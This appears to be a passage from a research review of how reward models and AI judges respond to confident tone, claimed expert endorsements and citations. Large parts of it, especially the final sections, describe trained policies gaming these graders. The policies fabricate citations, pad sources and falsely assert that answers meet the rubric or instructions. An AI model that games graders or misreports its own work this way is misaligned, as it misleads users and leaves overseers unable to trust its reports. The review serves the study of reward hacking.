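Human raters can also miss errors because of an answer's tone, and those mistakes carry over to a reward model trained on their ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

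| Instruction on tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most factual errors, yet the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Neither point explains why the crowdworkers reported fewer errors where the researchers found more.

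Separate raters scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. An answer can sound assertive without a phrase like "I'm certain" if it states everything as fact, so this correlation doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that annotators slightly preferred plain text to strengthened text. Nor does it prove that tone raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive.

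People seem to be less swayed by tone when answers are easy to check. In the study of model judges, nine people, three for each style of wording, assessed 100 question-answering examples using the reference answers. Their verdicts matched the correct labels 87.3% of the time for both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% of the time for hedged ones.

### When "I don't know" earns nothing

A grader can encourage unearned confidence even if tone doesn't affect its scores. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. Any guess that could be right earns more on average, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1. In a GRPO group of eight with one lucky guess, the guess gets the advantage of 2.65 calculated earlier, while an honest "I don't know" gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

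Deducting points for mistakes changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)c on average. This is better than "I don't know" only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a deduction of one point, the policy should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a deduction of three points, only when it is more than 75% likely.

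Human raters may penalize a missing answer more than a wrong one. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusing is not quite the same as admitting ignorance, but a reward model fitted to such scores could well score a wrong answer above no answer. Other parts of the reward can add to this effect, as when the length penalty made a policy overconfident.

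Users also can't rely on a model's tone to judge how certain it is. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assess political statements that professional fact-checkers had rated. They estimated the model's internal certainty separately and found that it was only weakly related to how assertive its explanations were. The explanations often sounded sure when internal certainty was low.

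In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. This doesn't show that graders cause the differences, because the models also differ in their training text and example answers. Training the same starting model against two graders, only one of which gives credit for admitting ignorance, would be a more direct test.

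## How graders respond to claims of expertise and endorsement

A policy can claim expertise for itself ("As a physician, I recommend this dose") or report that an expert approved its answer ("A physician reviewed this advice"). Almost all published measurements concern the second kind of claim. Many judges give a wrong answer a higher score when it comes with a claim of expert approval, with increases ranging from almost nothing to several percent, while a few judges give it a lower score.

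### Expert approval of wrong mathematics

The most direct measurements come from Hwang and colleagues, who added their seven kinds of persuasive sentence to wrong solutions. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote the solutions and was told to make mistakes in calculation, logic or notation without hinting at them. People then checked that a reader could follow the reasoning in each solution. A judge scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence.

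The researchers wrote five versions of each kind of sentence. All five authority sentences say that a mathematics expert checked the solution or helped with it, and none says the writer is an expert.

The main comparison used four judges on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each kind of sentence. The percentages in the table are relative to the original score, and the last column averages the paper's individual results.

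| Kind of sentence | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the judge approved such reasoning before) | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity (the writer's effort deserves a return) | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity (the judge is a model that values logic) | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority (an expert approved the solution) | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
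| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority (93% of people agree) | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The paper's average score increase of 2.49% for appeals to authority leaves out the six cases in which the score fell. Including them reduces the average to about 1.5% and moves authority from second place to fourth. Extra length alone can't explain the increases, because appeals to pity also lengthened the solutions but usually lowered their scores.

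The judges differed more than the average suggests. Expert approval raised the scores GPT-3.5-turbo gave by 3.3 to 6.2% across all six benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the change ranged from −1.3 to +2.7%. GPT-4o scored the endorsed solutions lower on five of the six benchmarks, by up to 2.3%.

These changes are small compared with the points the judges failed to deduct for the errors. Before anyone added a sentence, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the wrong solutions about 4 points out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. A wrong solution could earn some points because the instructions also gave credit for clear and complete reasoning, but 4 out of 5 is generous.

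Even a small change in score can matter in training. On the MATH benchmark, claiming expert approval raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave from 4.20 to 4.45. If that score served directly as the reward, with β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the claim appearing by about 12, raising its share from 1% of answers to 11%. Qwen 2.5 72B's average score rose by only 0.02 on MATH, which would multiply the odds by 1.2.

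Despite that small average, the incentive could be stronger if a few answers gained much more than the rest. The published averages don't show how the gains were distributed.

### Ten more judges

The paper concludes that all 14 of its judges are vulnerable to persuasion. This is true in the sense that each judge gave higher scores in response to at least one kind of sentence. But averaged over the six benchmarks, expert approval alone raised the scores given by ten judges and lowered those given by four (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-4o mini gave endorsed solutions lower scores on every benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B lowered their scores by 13% on one.

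Hwang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not much safer. They base this on all seven kinds of sentence together, and on comparisons such as GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini. Expert approval follows a different pattern within the Qwen 2.5 series, where the average rise shrinks steadily with size:

| Qwen 2.5 judge | Average change after expert approval |
|---|---|
| 1B | +8.6% |
| 3B | +5.4% |
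| 7B | +3.4% |
| 14B | +1.4% |
| 72B | +0.9% |

A developer who uses a small judge to save money may therefore get one that gives more credit for endorsements. This evidence comes from a single series of models, though, and Llama 3.1 shows the reverse, with a fall at 8B and almost no change at 70B.

Two further tests used Qwen 2.5 14B. In one, the judge compared two solutions to each of 100 MATH questions. Adding expert approval to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 41%, mostly by turning ties into wins. With so few questions, a change of that size could be due to chance.

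Combining persuasive sentences had a clearer effect. Expert approval alone raised this judge's scores by 0.4 to 2.2%, while expert approval with a consistency sentence raised them by 5.5 to 9.7%. A policy could learn such combinations during training, so tests of single sentences may understate how much it could raise its scores. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of only some of the seven kinds of persuasion.

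The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it can't show whether an endorsement raises the scores of right ones as much. If it raised them more, training would give a policy some incentive to save the claim for answers likely to be right.

### Experts and majorities

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, attached statements of authority to wrong options and measured how often five models still picked the right option. Two of the five, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, write out long reasoning before they decide. On factual questions with ten options each, average accuracy fell from 61 to 47% in mathematics, from 55 to 39% in chemistry, from 68 to 51% in history and from 77 to 66% in psychology.

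Reasoning helped in some subjects. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics, where it could work out the answer, but 17 in history, which depends mostly on recall.

The same kind of statement did little harm when the models chose between two answers from human-preference datasets. Average accuracy changed by between −1 and +8 points, and on one dataset the models did better when the claim of authority was attached to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the claim may have led the models to check more closely.

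False reports of majority opinion showed the opposite pattern. They cut average accuracy by 17 to 38 points on the preference datasets, but by 4 points at most on factual questions. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that the claim of 93% agreement did little to help wrong mathematical answers. In training, rewarding claims of popularity may therefore be a greater danger on open-ended requests, and rewarding claims of expert approval a greater danger on factual ones.

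Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the smaller reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics with no statement added was 37% in one of the paper's experiments and 57% in another. The paper also describes its authority statements partly as references, so invented sources may account for some of the effect. Other work uses "authority bias" for fake references alone. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, illustrates it with an invented 2021 paper about phone batteries.

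### The endorser's rank

A policy that invents an endorser can also choose the endorser's job. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether the endorser's rank matters in *Who Endorsed It?*. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, along with one line reporting which answer some person thought was right. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's title changed.

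People of higher rank generally had more influence, and in medicine most of the increase came at the top of the scale. The table shows results for three models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when the person endorsed a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no endorsement | Change, third-year student | Change, chief resident | Change, physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | −3.3 points | −9.3 points | −35.6 points |
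| Phi-4-Reasoning | 69.5% | −3.0 points | −9.7 points | −37.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.3% | −0.6 points | −3.8 points | −22.5 points |

The DeepSeek model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the right answer.

The pattern has exceptions, especially in algebra, where Qwen 2.5 14B became more accurate when someone endorsed a wrong answer, whatever the person's rank. Its accuracy had started at only 29.5%, and several other models were close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

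The experiment took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, with no written reasoning. This probably explains the poor algebra. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are no safer, because the models had no chance to reason.

Mammen and colleagues then changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded activations while a model read correct answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no job titles, and took the average difference between the two. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this difference from the model's activations brought its accuracy back toward normal. Adding the difference gave low-ranking endorsers more influence.

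This suggests that models represent an expert style and an expert title in partly the same way. The paper does not report the result of subtracting a random direction of the same size, which would show how specific the effect is.

All 11 models answered questions rather than grading answers. The results apply most directly to a judge that works out its own solution before scoring the policy's, since a false endorsement could lead it to the same wrong solution. They are weaker evidence about a reward model, which produces a score without choosing an answer.

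Other studies have also found that models give extra weight to experts when answering questions. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same opinion influenced models more when it came from human experts than from friends or other language models. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions about common misconceptions after seeing other answers. When all the other answers were wrong, labelling them as authoritative raised the average measure of agreement with falsehoods from 0.26 to 0.40. The labels made almost no difference when some or all of the answers were right.

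In one recent experiment, the source named for a claim affected how often a model grader accepted it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a list of possible errors and a note alleging that the agent's work contained them all. When the note named a domain expert as its source, the judge marked 80% of the errors it had left unmarked without the note. The share was 68% for a "reviewer", 62% with no named source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another model judge. Most of the effect therefore came from the allegation itself, and naming an expert added 18 percentage points compared with naming no source.

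If graders give higher scores to answers that claim a higher-ranking title, training would favor such claims, because the policy can write "board-certified physician" as easily as "medical student".

In Brown and colleagues' main experiment, the note came from outside the agent's work and concerned overall success or failure. A false report of expert approval made the judges pass work they had correctly failed in 12% of cases with Sonnet 4.6, 13% with GPT-OSS-120B, 25% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 28% with Qwen3-235B. False blame was more effective than false approval on four of the five sets of tasks.

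A policy can normally write only in its own output, not in the judge's instructions. Moving the note alleging errors from the instructions to the agent's own turns cut its effect on Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 43%. A policy that reports an expert's approval would also be making its claim in its own turns, so the claim would probably influence the judge less than the main results suggest. Brown and colleagues did not test claims of success placed in the agent's turns.

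### First-person credentials

No published experiment appears to have measured how a reward model or a model judge scores an answer that says "as a physician" against the same answer without that phrase. In the nearest studies, the credential appears outside the answer. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a user who claims to be a board-certified physician presses a false medical claim on a model that is answering questions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) shows that a user's stated profession, when it fits the question, changes how strongly a model's activations represent expertise. Only *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) involves grading, and it finds that GPT-4o favors answers labelled as an expert's.

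There is even less evidence for reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for flaws in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, using generated explanations and 50 pairs of answers. It identified six features as possible targets for reward hacking, including "polished or prestigious language". Such language can suggest expertise without stating a credential, and the activation experiment gives some reason to think that models treat it the same way as a stated credential.

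The results for endorsements don't show whether a first-person credential would raise or lower a score. A judge that identifies the answer as a language model's could treat "I have practised medicine for twenty years" as false and mark the answer down, whereas it usually can't rule out that an expert reviewed the text. Another judge might reward the credential for the same reason people trust doctors. An experiment could add the credential to right and wrong answers and compare their scores with those of the same answers with a neutral sentence of equal length instead.

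## How graders respond to citations

A citation can fail in two ways, and either failure can look exactly like a good citation. Suppose an answer about a medicine says that 10 mg a day is safe for children and cites a journal article. If the article found that dose safe for children, the citation is good evidence. If the article studied only adults, it doesn't support the claim. If the article doesn't exist, the policy has invented it.

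A grader that can't search can use only the answer's text and what it learned in training. It can detect a publication date in the future or a book title unrelated to the sentence. It may have learned what a famous paper found, and it may recognize a false claim whatever source the answer cites. But it can't distinguish an obscure article from an invented one, or check the contents of an unfamiliar article. If developers include the source's text in the grader's input, the grader can at least check whether the source supports the sentence.

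Looking up a reference doesn't always settle whether it exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked model-written citations against five databases of research papers and court cases. On a sample of 50, the results matched hand-assigned labels only 46% of the time, partly because the databases are incomplete.

### Early tests with invented references

Researchers began testing judges with fake references in 2024. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues credit an experiment by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues with showing that fabricated citations could make a judge less accurate. They ran their own test on 150 pairs of answers from human-preference and similar datasets. A language model added an invented source to one answer in each pair, such as a book with a plausible author, title and page number. Six judges compared the answers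 with and without the invented source.

The judges sometimes changed their verdicts even when the answers stayed the same, so the useful figure is the difference between the two columns of percentages.

| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Same verdict after an invented citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
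| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

With only 150 pairs, the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance. The figures also count changes in either direction, so they don't show how often a citation helped the answer that contained it. But Ye and colleagues describe a case in which a judge gave the citations as a reason for its choice, although they were fake.

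Invented web addresses affected all six judges less than invented books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models. Another possible reason is that an address, unlike a quotation, doesn't add a sentence that seems to confirm the claim.

### When adding references backfired

Another experiment from 2024 had the opposite result. It tested whether a developer could raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark scored by a model judge, just by adding many references to the model's answers. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and a small Llama 3 model wrote the answers.

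They tried two methods. In one, they sorted the benchmark's topics into 11 broad subjects, such as web development and cybersecurity, collected real references for each, and appended them to the answers. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, and spread them through the small model's answers in a formal citation style.

Appending references and spreading them through the text both made the results much worse, with reported losses of 49% and 48% respectively. In many cases the judge called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for lowering the score.

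Whether the sources were real can't explain the difference between the two experiments, since real references hurt the answers here and invented ones often changed verdicts in the other test. Where the references were placed doesn't explain much either, because both ways of placing them did about equally badly.

Relevance is a more likely explanation. Ye and colleagues' invented book was tailored to the sentence it supported. The references in the stuffing test suited a broad subject or another model's answer, so many had little to do with the text around them. The stuffing test also used more references, and the judge in that benchmark is instructed to value concise answers. Many of the benchmark's prompts are requests for technical help, where a list of papers adds little.

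The choice of judge probably also mattered. GPT-4o mini had also marked down claims of expert approval in Hwang and colleagues' tests. A policy might learn to leave out both kinds of claim if trained against GPT-4o mini, but to add them if trained against ChatGPT.

### Citations that make a model suspicious

A larger experiment suggests that the same citation can make some models more trusting and others more skeptical. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false statements about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each statement came with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. A judge given the correct answers then marked which responses contained hallucinations, which are false statements generated by a model.

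On false statements, fabricated citations reduced hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points. They increased hallucinations in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 4.6 points, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2.

Fabricated citations made all seven models do worse on true statements. Hallucinations rose by 22.3 points for Llama, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the three models that had done better on false statements. This would happen if a citation made them doubt the statement next to it, whether true or false. Such a model, used as a grader, could penalize citations in both right and wrong answers.

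For GPT 5.4 mini, real citations increased hallucinations on true statements by 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated ones, so whether a source was real made only a limited difference. The comparison isn't clean, because the "real" citations for general knowledge came from papers on other subjects and didn't support the statements. The judge also knew which citations were fake, so it may have marked some responses down for accepting a source rather than for denying a fact. The journal's prestige had almost no effect.

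These models were responding to statements, not grading answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller in graders. But the experiment shows why an average over several graders could hide opposite incentives.

### Changing both answers at once

Recent judges still make many mistakes when a wrong answer looks scholarly. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* used 500 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the wrong answers to include one or two invented citations, prestigious institutions and academic jargon, and the right answers to sound casual or unsure. Three judges then had to choose the correct answer from each pair without explaining their choice.

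| Judge | Errors with ordinary instructions | Errors with a warning | Errors after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 25.2% | 34.4% |

With ordinary instructions, Gemma did no better than guessing. But these error rates don't measure the effect of citations alone. A judge could prefer the wrong answer because it cites a study, because it uses academic language or because the right answer hedges ("not totally sure though"). The paper gives no error rates for the same pairs before the rewriting, so the judges may have got some of them wrong anyway.

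A second test in the paper also used TruthfulQA, but the wrong answers sounded certain instead of scholarly, and the right answers were meant to sound uncertain. Error rates were only 1.0% for Claude, 7.6% for gpt-oss and 7.2% for Gemma, so tone alone seems unlikely to explain the much higher rates in the citation test. But to isolate the effect of citations, an experiment would have to add a citation to one answer and leave the other unchanged.

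Adding a citation can also change what an answer claims. One question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* confirmed. The right answer is that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the wrong answer is that Wakefield "documented a link" in a 1998 paper. The paper did suggest a link, but the journal later retracted it. The wrong answer is misleading about the science but responds more directly to the question.

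The warning in the table tells the judge that references and academic language don't make an answer more correct, and not to penalize an answer for sounding unsure. In self-critique, the judge reviews its first decision for bias and then decides again. Of Claude's 106 initial mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. In the Wakefield case, the judge recognized during self-critique that the research was fraudulent but still found no bias in its decision, reasoning that it could have chosen the answer for its relevance.

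The benchmark can't show whether the warning also makes judges penalize good citations. Every invented citation appears in a wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. That judge would be useless for grading research reports, which need good citations. A fair test of the warning would also include right answers with real, relevant sources.

### People also reward quantity

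Human voters also tend to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous models with web search. They fitted the votes with the same formula that reward models use, adding features such as the number of citations.

The coefficient for citations was 0.209. An answer that scored one unit higher for citations on the study's normalized scale, and was otherwise equal, would win about 55% of the time. If a reward model learned a preference of that size, ideal training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the answer with more citations by about 8.

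The researchers then had a language model open the cited pages for about 800 conversations and check each citation against its claim. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters therefore gave almost as much credit for an irrelevant source as for a supporting one, perhaps because few of them opened the links.

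These are correlations. Longer answers also won more often, and they have more room for citations. Models that search more widely may both cite more and write better answers. Adding irrelevant links to one of two identical answers would show whether the links themselves win votes.

Naboulsi tested a simple stand-in for a reward model that chose between answers using only the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. It chose answers from a finished OLMo 2 model over answers from its base version 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. Nearly all of its preference therefore came from the number of citations rather than how convincing they looked.

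In the main experiment, 12 open models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct source to cite. Among the models with further training, 39.5% of answers to a neutral prompt contained at least one fabricated citation. The share rose to 68.9% with a request for citations. A request for a longer answer, with no mention of sources, raised it to 47.1%, so length explains only part of the increase. Base models rarely cited anything. A request for citations reduced fabrication in the three base models originally tested but increased it in a fourth added later.

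Models developed most of their habit of fabricating citations before training on preferences. Compared with base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times as high after training on example answers and 17 times as high after DPO. The last training stage didn't raise the odds further. As with sycophancy, imitating example answers seems to account for much of the behavior, but this doesn't rule out an indirect influence from graders.

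In the three model families, the preference stage (DPO) raised the share of answers with a citation by 18 to 21 percentage points. That fits a preference for more citations, but it doesn't prove that the preference led the models to fabricate them. As Naboulsi points out, the models may instead have become better at following instructions to cite, and only an experiment that changes the reward during training could tell the two explanations apart.

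### Rewards for research agents

Research agents search the web, read pages and write answers with sources. If the reward checks only the final answer and the format of the search requests, an agent can cite sources that played no part in its reasoning. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The agent makes valid searches and earns a high reward, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return. Its searches may also become repetitive. The sources are real, and some may support the answer, but citing them misrepresents how the agent reached it.

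Rewarding accurate citations can encourage a model to copy its sources. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write long research reports and based part of its reward on whether the citations supported its claims. An agent can score well on this measure by copying sentences word for word, because a page always supports its own sentences, but the resulting report may contain little analysis.

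To counter such tricks, a language model compares several of the agent's reports during training and writes new rubric items. Some reward useful discoveries, and others subtract points for bad habits such as copying. The system then drops any item that gives all the reports the same score, since that item can't help rank them. A penalty for copying therefore disappears if all the reports contain copied material or none do, until the model writes a new one.

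The agent's score on a benchmark of scientific reports rose from 72.3 to 88.3 after reinforcement learning. The benchmark measures citation accuracy along with other aspects of quality.

A stricter design opens the sources. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions that require several linked discoveries. Suppose a question asks for a film whose director was born in a certain port and whose composer studied with a certain pianist. A language model first splits the question into separate facts. For each answer, a judge then carries out three steps:

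1. It checks that the answer names the people and things involved, such as the director and the composer.
2. It reads what the agent retrieved from the cited pages and checks that this text supports each fact.
3. It keeps only the supported facts that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The agent gains nothing here by inventing a web address, because it has retrieved no text from that address. The connection requirement stops the agent from naming a different director born in the port and citing an accurate biography.

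The reward is R = (1 − α)·C + α·C·F, where α is 0.3 and C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. F is the share of facts that pass all three steps, divided by the highest share in the group. A correct answer with no supported facts therefore receives 0.7, the best-supported correct answer can receive 1, and a wrong answer receives 0 however well it cites its sources.

Each restriction improved accuracy. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, the smaller agent answered 17.5% correctly with the full reward and 14.7% when training rewarded only correctness. Without the connection requirement, it learned to collect facts unrelated to its answer, and accuracy fell to 15.1%. When wrong answers could also earn credit for supported facts, accuracy fell to 13.3%, lower than with no citation reward.

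The design still leaves some room for padding. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an irrelevant page doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as other pages support the facts. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer to stop the agent from earning reward by citing huge numbers of pages. The larger agent didn't come close to that limit. On questions that all the agents could finish, it cited 4.3 pages on average, compared with 3.5 for the agent rewarded only for correct answers. It also supported 6.6 out of 10.1 facts, while the other agent supported 5.3.

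The judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 decisions about whether the cited pages supported a fact. Those decisions came from ten answers, all by an agent that had not yet been trained against the judge. Agreement could be lower on later answers, since training rewards answers the judge mistakenly accepts.

Checking sources on the open web is harder still. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to review citations that the databases had not confirmed. In a hand-checked sample, the model was right about 43 of the 45 citations it labeled real, but only 48 of the 60 it labeled fabricated. A reward based on these labels would sometimes penalize a policy for citing a real source.

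Partway through the study, the checker's share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish why. In a training run, a shift like that would lower the reward for citing sources even if the policy's citations were as good as before.

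## Policies that learn to vouch for their own answers

Most of the results so far come from fixed tests, which show what a grader rewards but not what a policy learns from it. For self-certification, there is also direct evidence from training. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat the rubric's words, such as by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing the work. They present this as their reading of the literature, not as an established finding. Two studies from October 2026 have since measured the habit.

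### Full marks for a missing derivation

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, each of which had its own rubric. On a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, an answer earned 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with the measurement temperature. The judge, Qwen3-32B, returned "true" or "false" for each criterion without an explanation. The reward was the share of the available points that the answer earned.

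The researchers compared two ways of preparing a policy for this training. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, while the policy could not. In the imitation run, the teacher wrote complete answers and the policy learned to reproduce them. In the on-policy distillation run, the policy wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each token. Both policies then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge.

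After 600 steps, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or described the answer as correct, well structured or long enough. The same judge then regraded the answers with such phrases, but was told to give no credit for bare claims.

| | Imitation run | Distillation run |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by the search | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
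| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

In the imitation run, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, and only those could lose points. They lost an average of 0.57 points each. Since the maximum score is 1, they averaged at most 0.43 after regrading.

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function for a system with a minimum-separation rule. The partition function is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, like Z(x) in the formula for ideal training. The judge scored the imitation run's answer 1.000, though the published excerpt contains no formula. The excerpt describes the answer as presenting the partition function and deriving the distribution, includes the sentence "The answer is at least 7000 words long", and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria."

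The claim about length was almost certainly false too. Seven thousand English words take up roughly 9,000 tokens, and the judge's input was limited to 8,192, including the question and the rubric.

The policy from the distillation run wrote out the partition function, expressed the separation rule as an inequality, and gave a formula for the probability of each arrangement. Its answer scored 0.648. If both answers had come from the same policy in one GRPO group, training would have favored the one without the derivation.

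The small drop in the distillation run's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge regraded only 1.7% of that run's answers and the average could not have fallen by more than about 0.02. Answers whose self-praise the phrase search missed kept their original scores. In the imitation run, the stricter instruction may also have lowered the scores of some good answers.

In another test, which did not use the phrase search, GPT-4o mini graded every answer to a set of held-out questions and was told to ignore bare claims. For the policies with 3 billion parameters, the imitation run scored 0.682 and the distillation run 0.735. For those with 7 billion, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. Distillation still scored higher, but by far less than in the table. The judge and the questions were different, and the policies may have come from a different point in training, so a drop as large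 as the one from 0.830 to 0.404 may not be typical.

The judge's lenient grading also weakened the training signal in the imitation run. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions. On those questions, the rubric score did not reward a real derivation more than a claim of one. Only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could separate the answers, and standard GRPO gives even tiny differences a large weight when the rubric scores are tied.

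### Where the habit may have started

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy's habit of vouching for its answers started with the teacher. In the imitation run, the teacher was given the rubric and told to maximize its score, so its answers may have combined real content with assurances that they met the requirements, and the policy may have copied both. Reinforcement learning then made the assurances more common, because the judge treated them as evidence. The teacher in the distillation run was also given the rubric, but it never wrote a complete answer for the policy to copy.

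The experiment doesn't settle this hypothesis. The teacher was instructed not to mention the rubric, points or scoring, which should have discouraged the most obvious claims but didn't rule out sentences such as "This answer is complete."

In tests on medical questions, imitation also left a policy with less varied output than distillation did, and later reinforcement learning improved it less. Training such a policy to add an assurance may be easier than training it to produce a better answer. Repeating the run with every assurance removed from the teacher's answers would help separate the effect of less varied output from the effect of copying those assurances.

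In a related imitation run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer and dropped the instruction to maximize its score. The policy then learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation (rearranging stored files so that each is in one piece), it wrote bullet points telling the reader to discuss performance, provide a numerical example and give a clear final answer. The judge gave this outline 30 out of 30, although it didn't explain any of these points.

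After 896 steps of reinforcement learning, 42.6% of the answers contained at least five such bullet points. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search for outlines can also flag legitimate practical advice, so not all of those answers were attempts to earn undeserved credit.

Changing the teacher's instructions therefore changed the trick but did not end it. This fits the idea that a policy gets its first tricks from its teacher, but it also shows that much depends on the judge, which in both runs gave credit for content that an answer only mentioned. Outlines contain no claims of authority, so a developer who removed every such claim from the answers would still have had this problem.

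### The same policy with different graders

Training one starting model against several graders tests the grader's role more directly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes such a comparison on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table shows how many of each policy's 541 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and how many of those explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions.

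| Policy | Summary or self-assessment at the end | Explicit claim of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10 | 1 |
| After training with Rubric-RM-8B | 17 | 1 |
| After training with Rubric-ARM-8B | 133 | 56 |
| After training with the paper's own method, ReVeR | 23 at most | 2 at most |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM-8B claimed far more often that it had followed the instructions, even though it followed them less often. Under strict checking, it followed every instruction on 63.4% of the prompts, compared with 72.1% for the base policy. On MulDimIF, another instruction-following test, its accuracy fell from 51.7 to 39.3.

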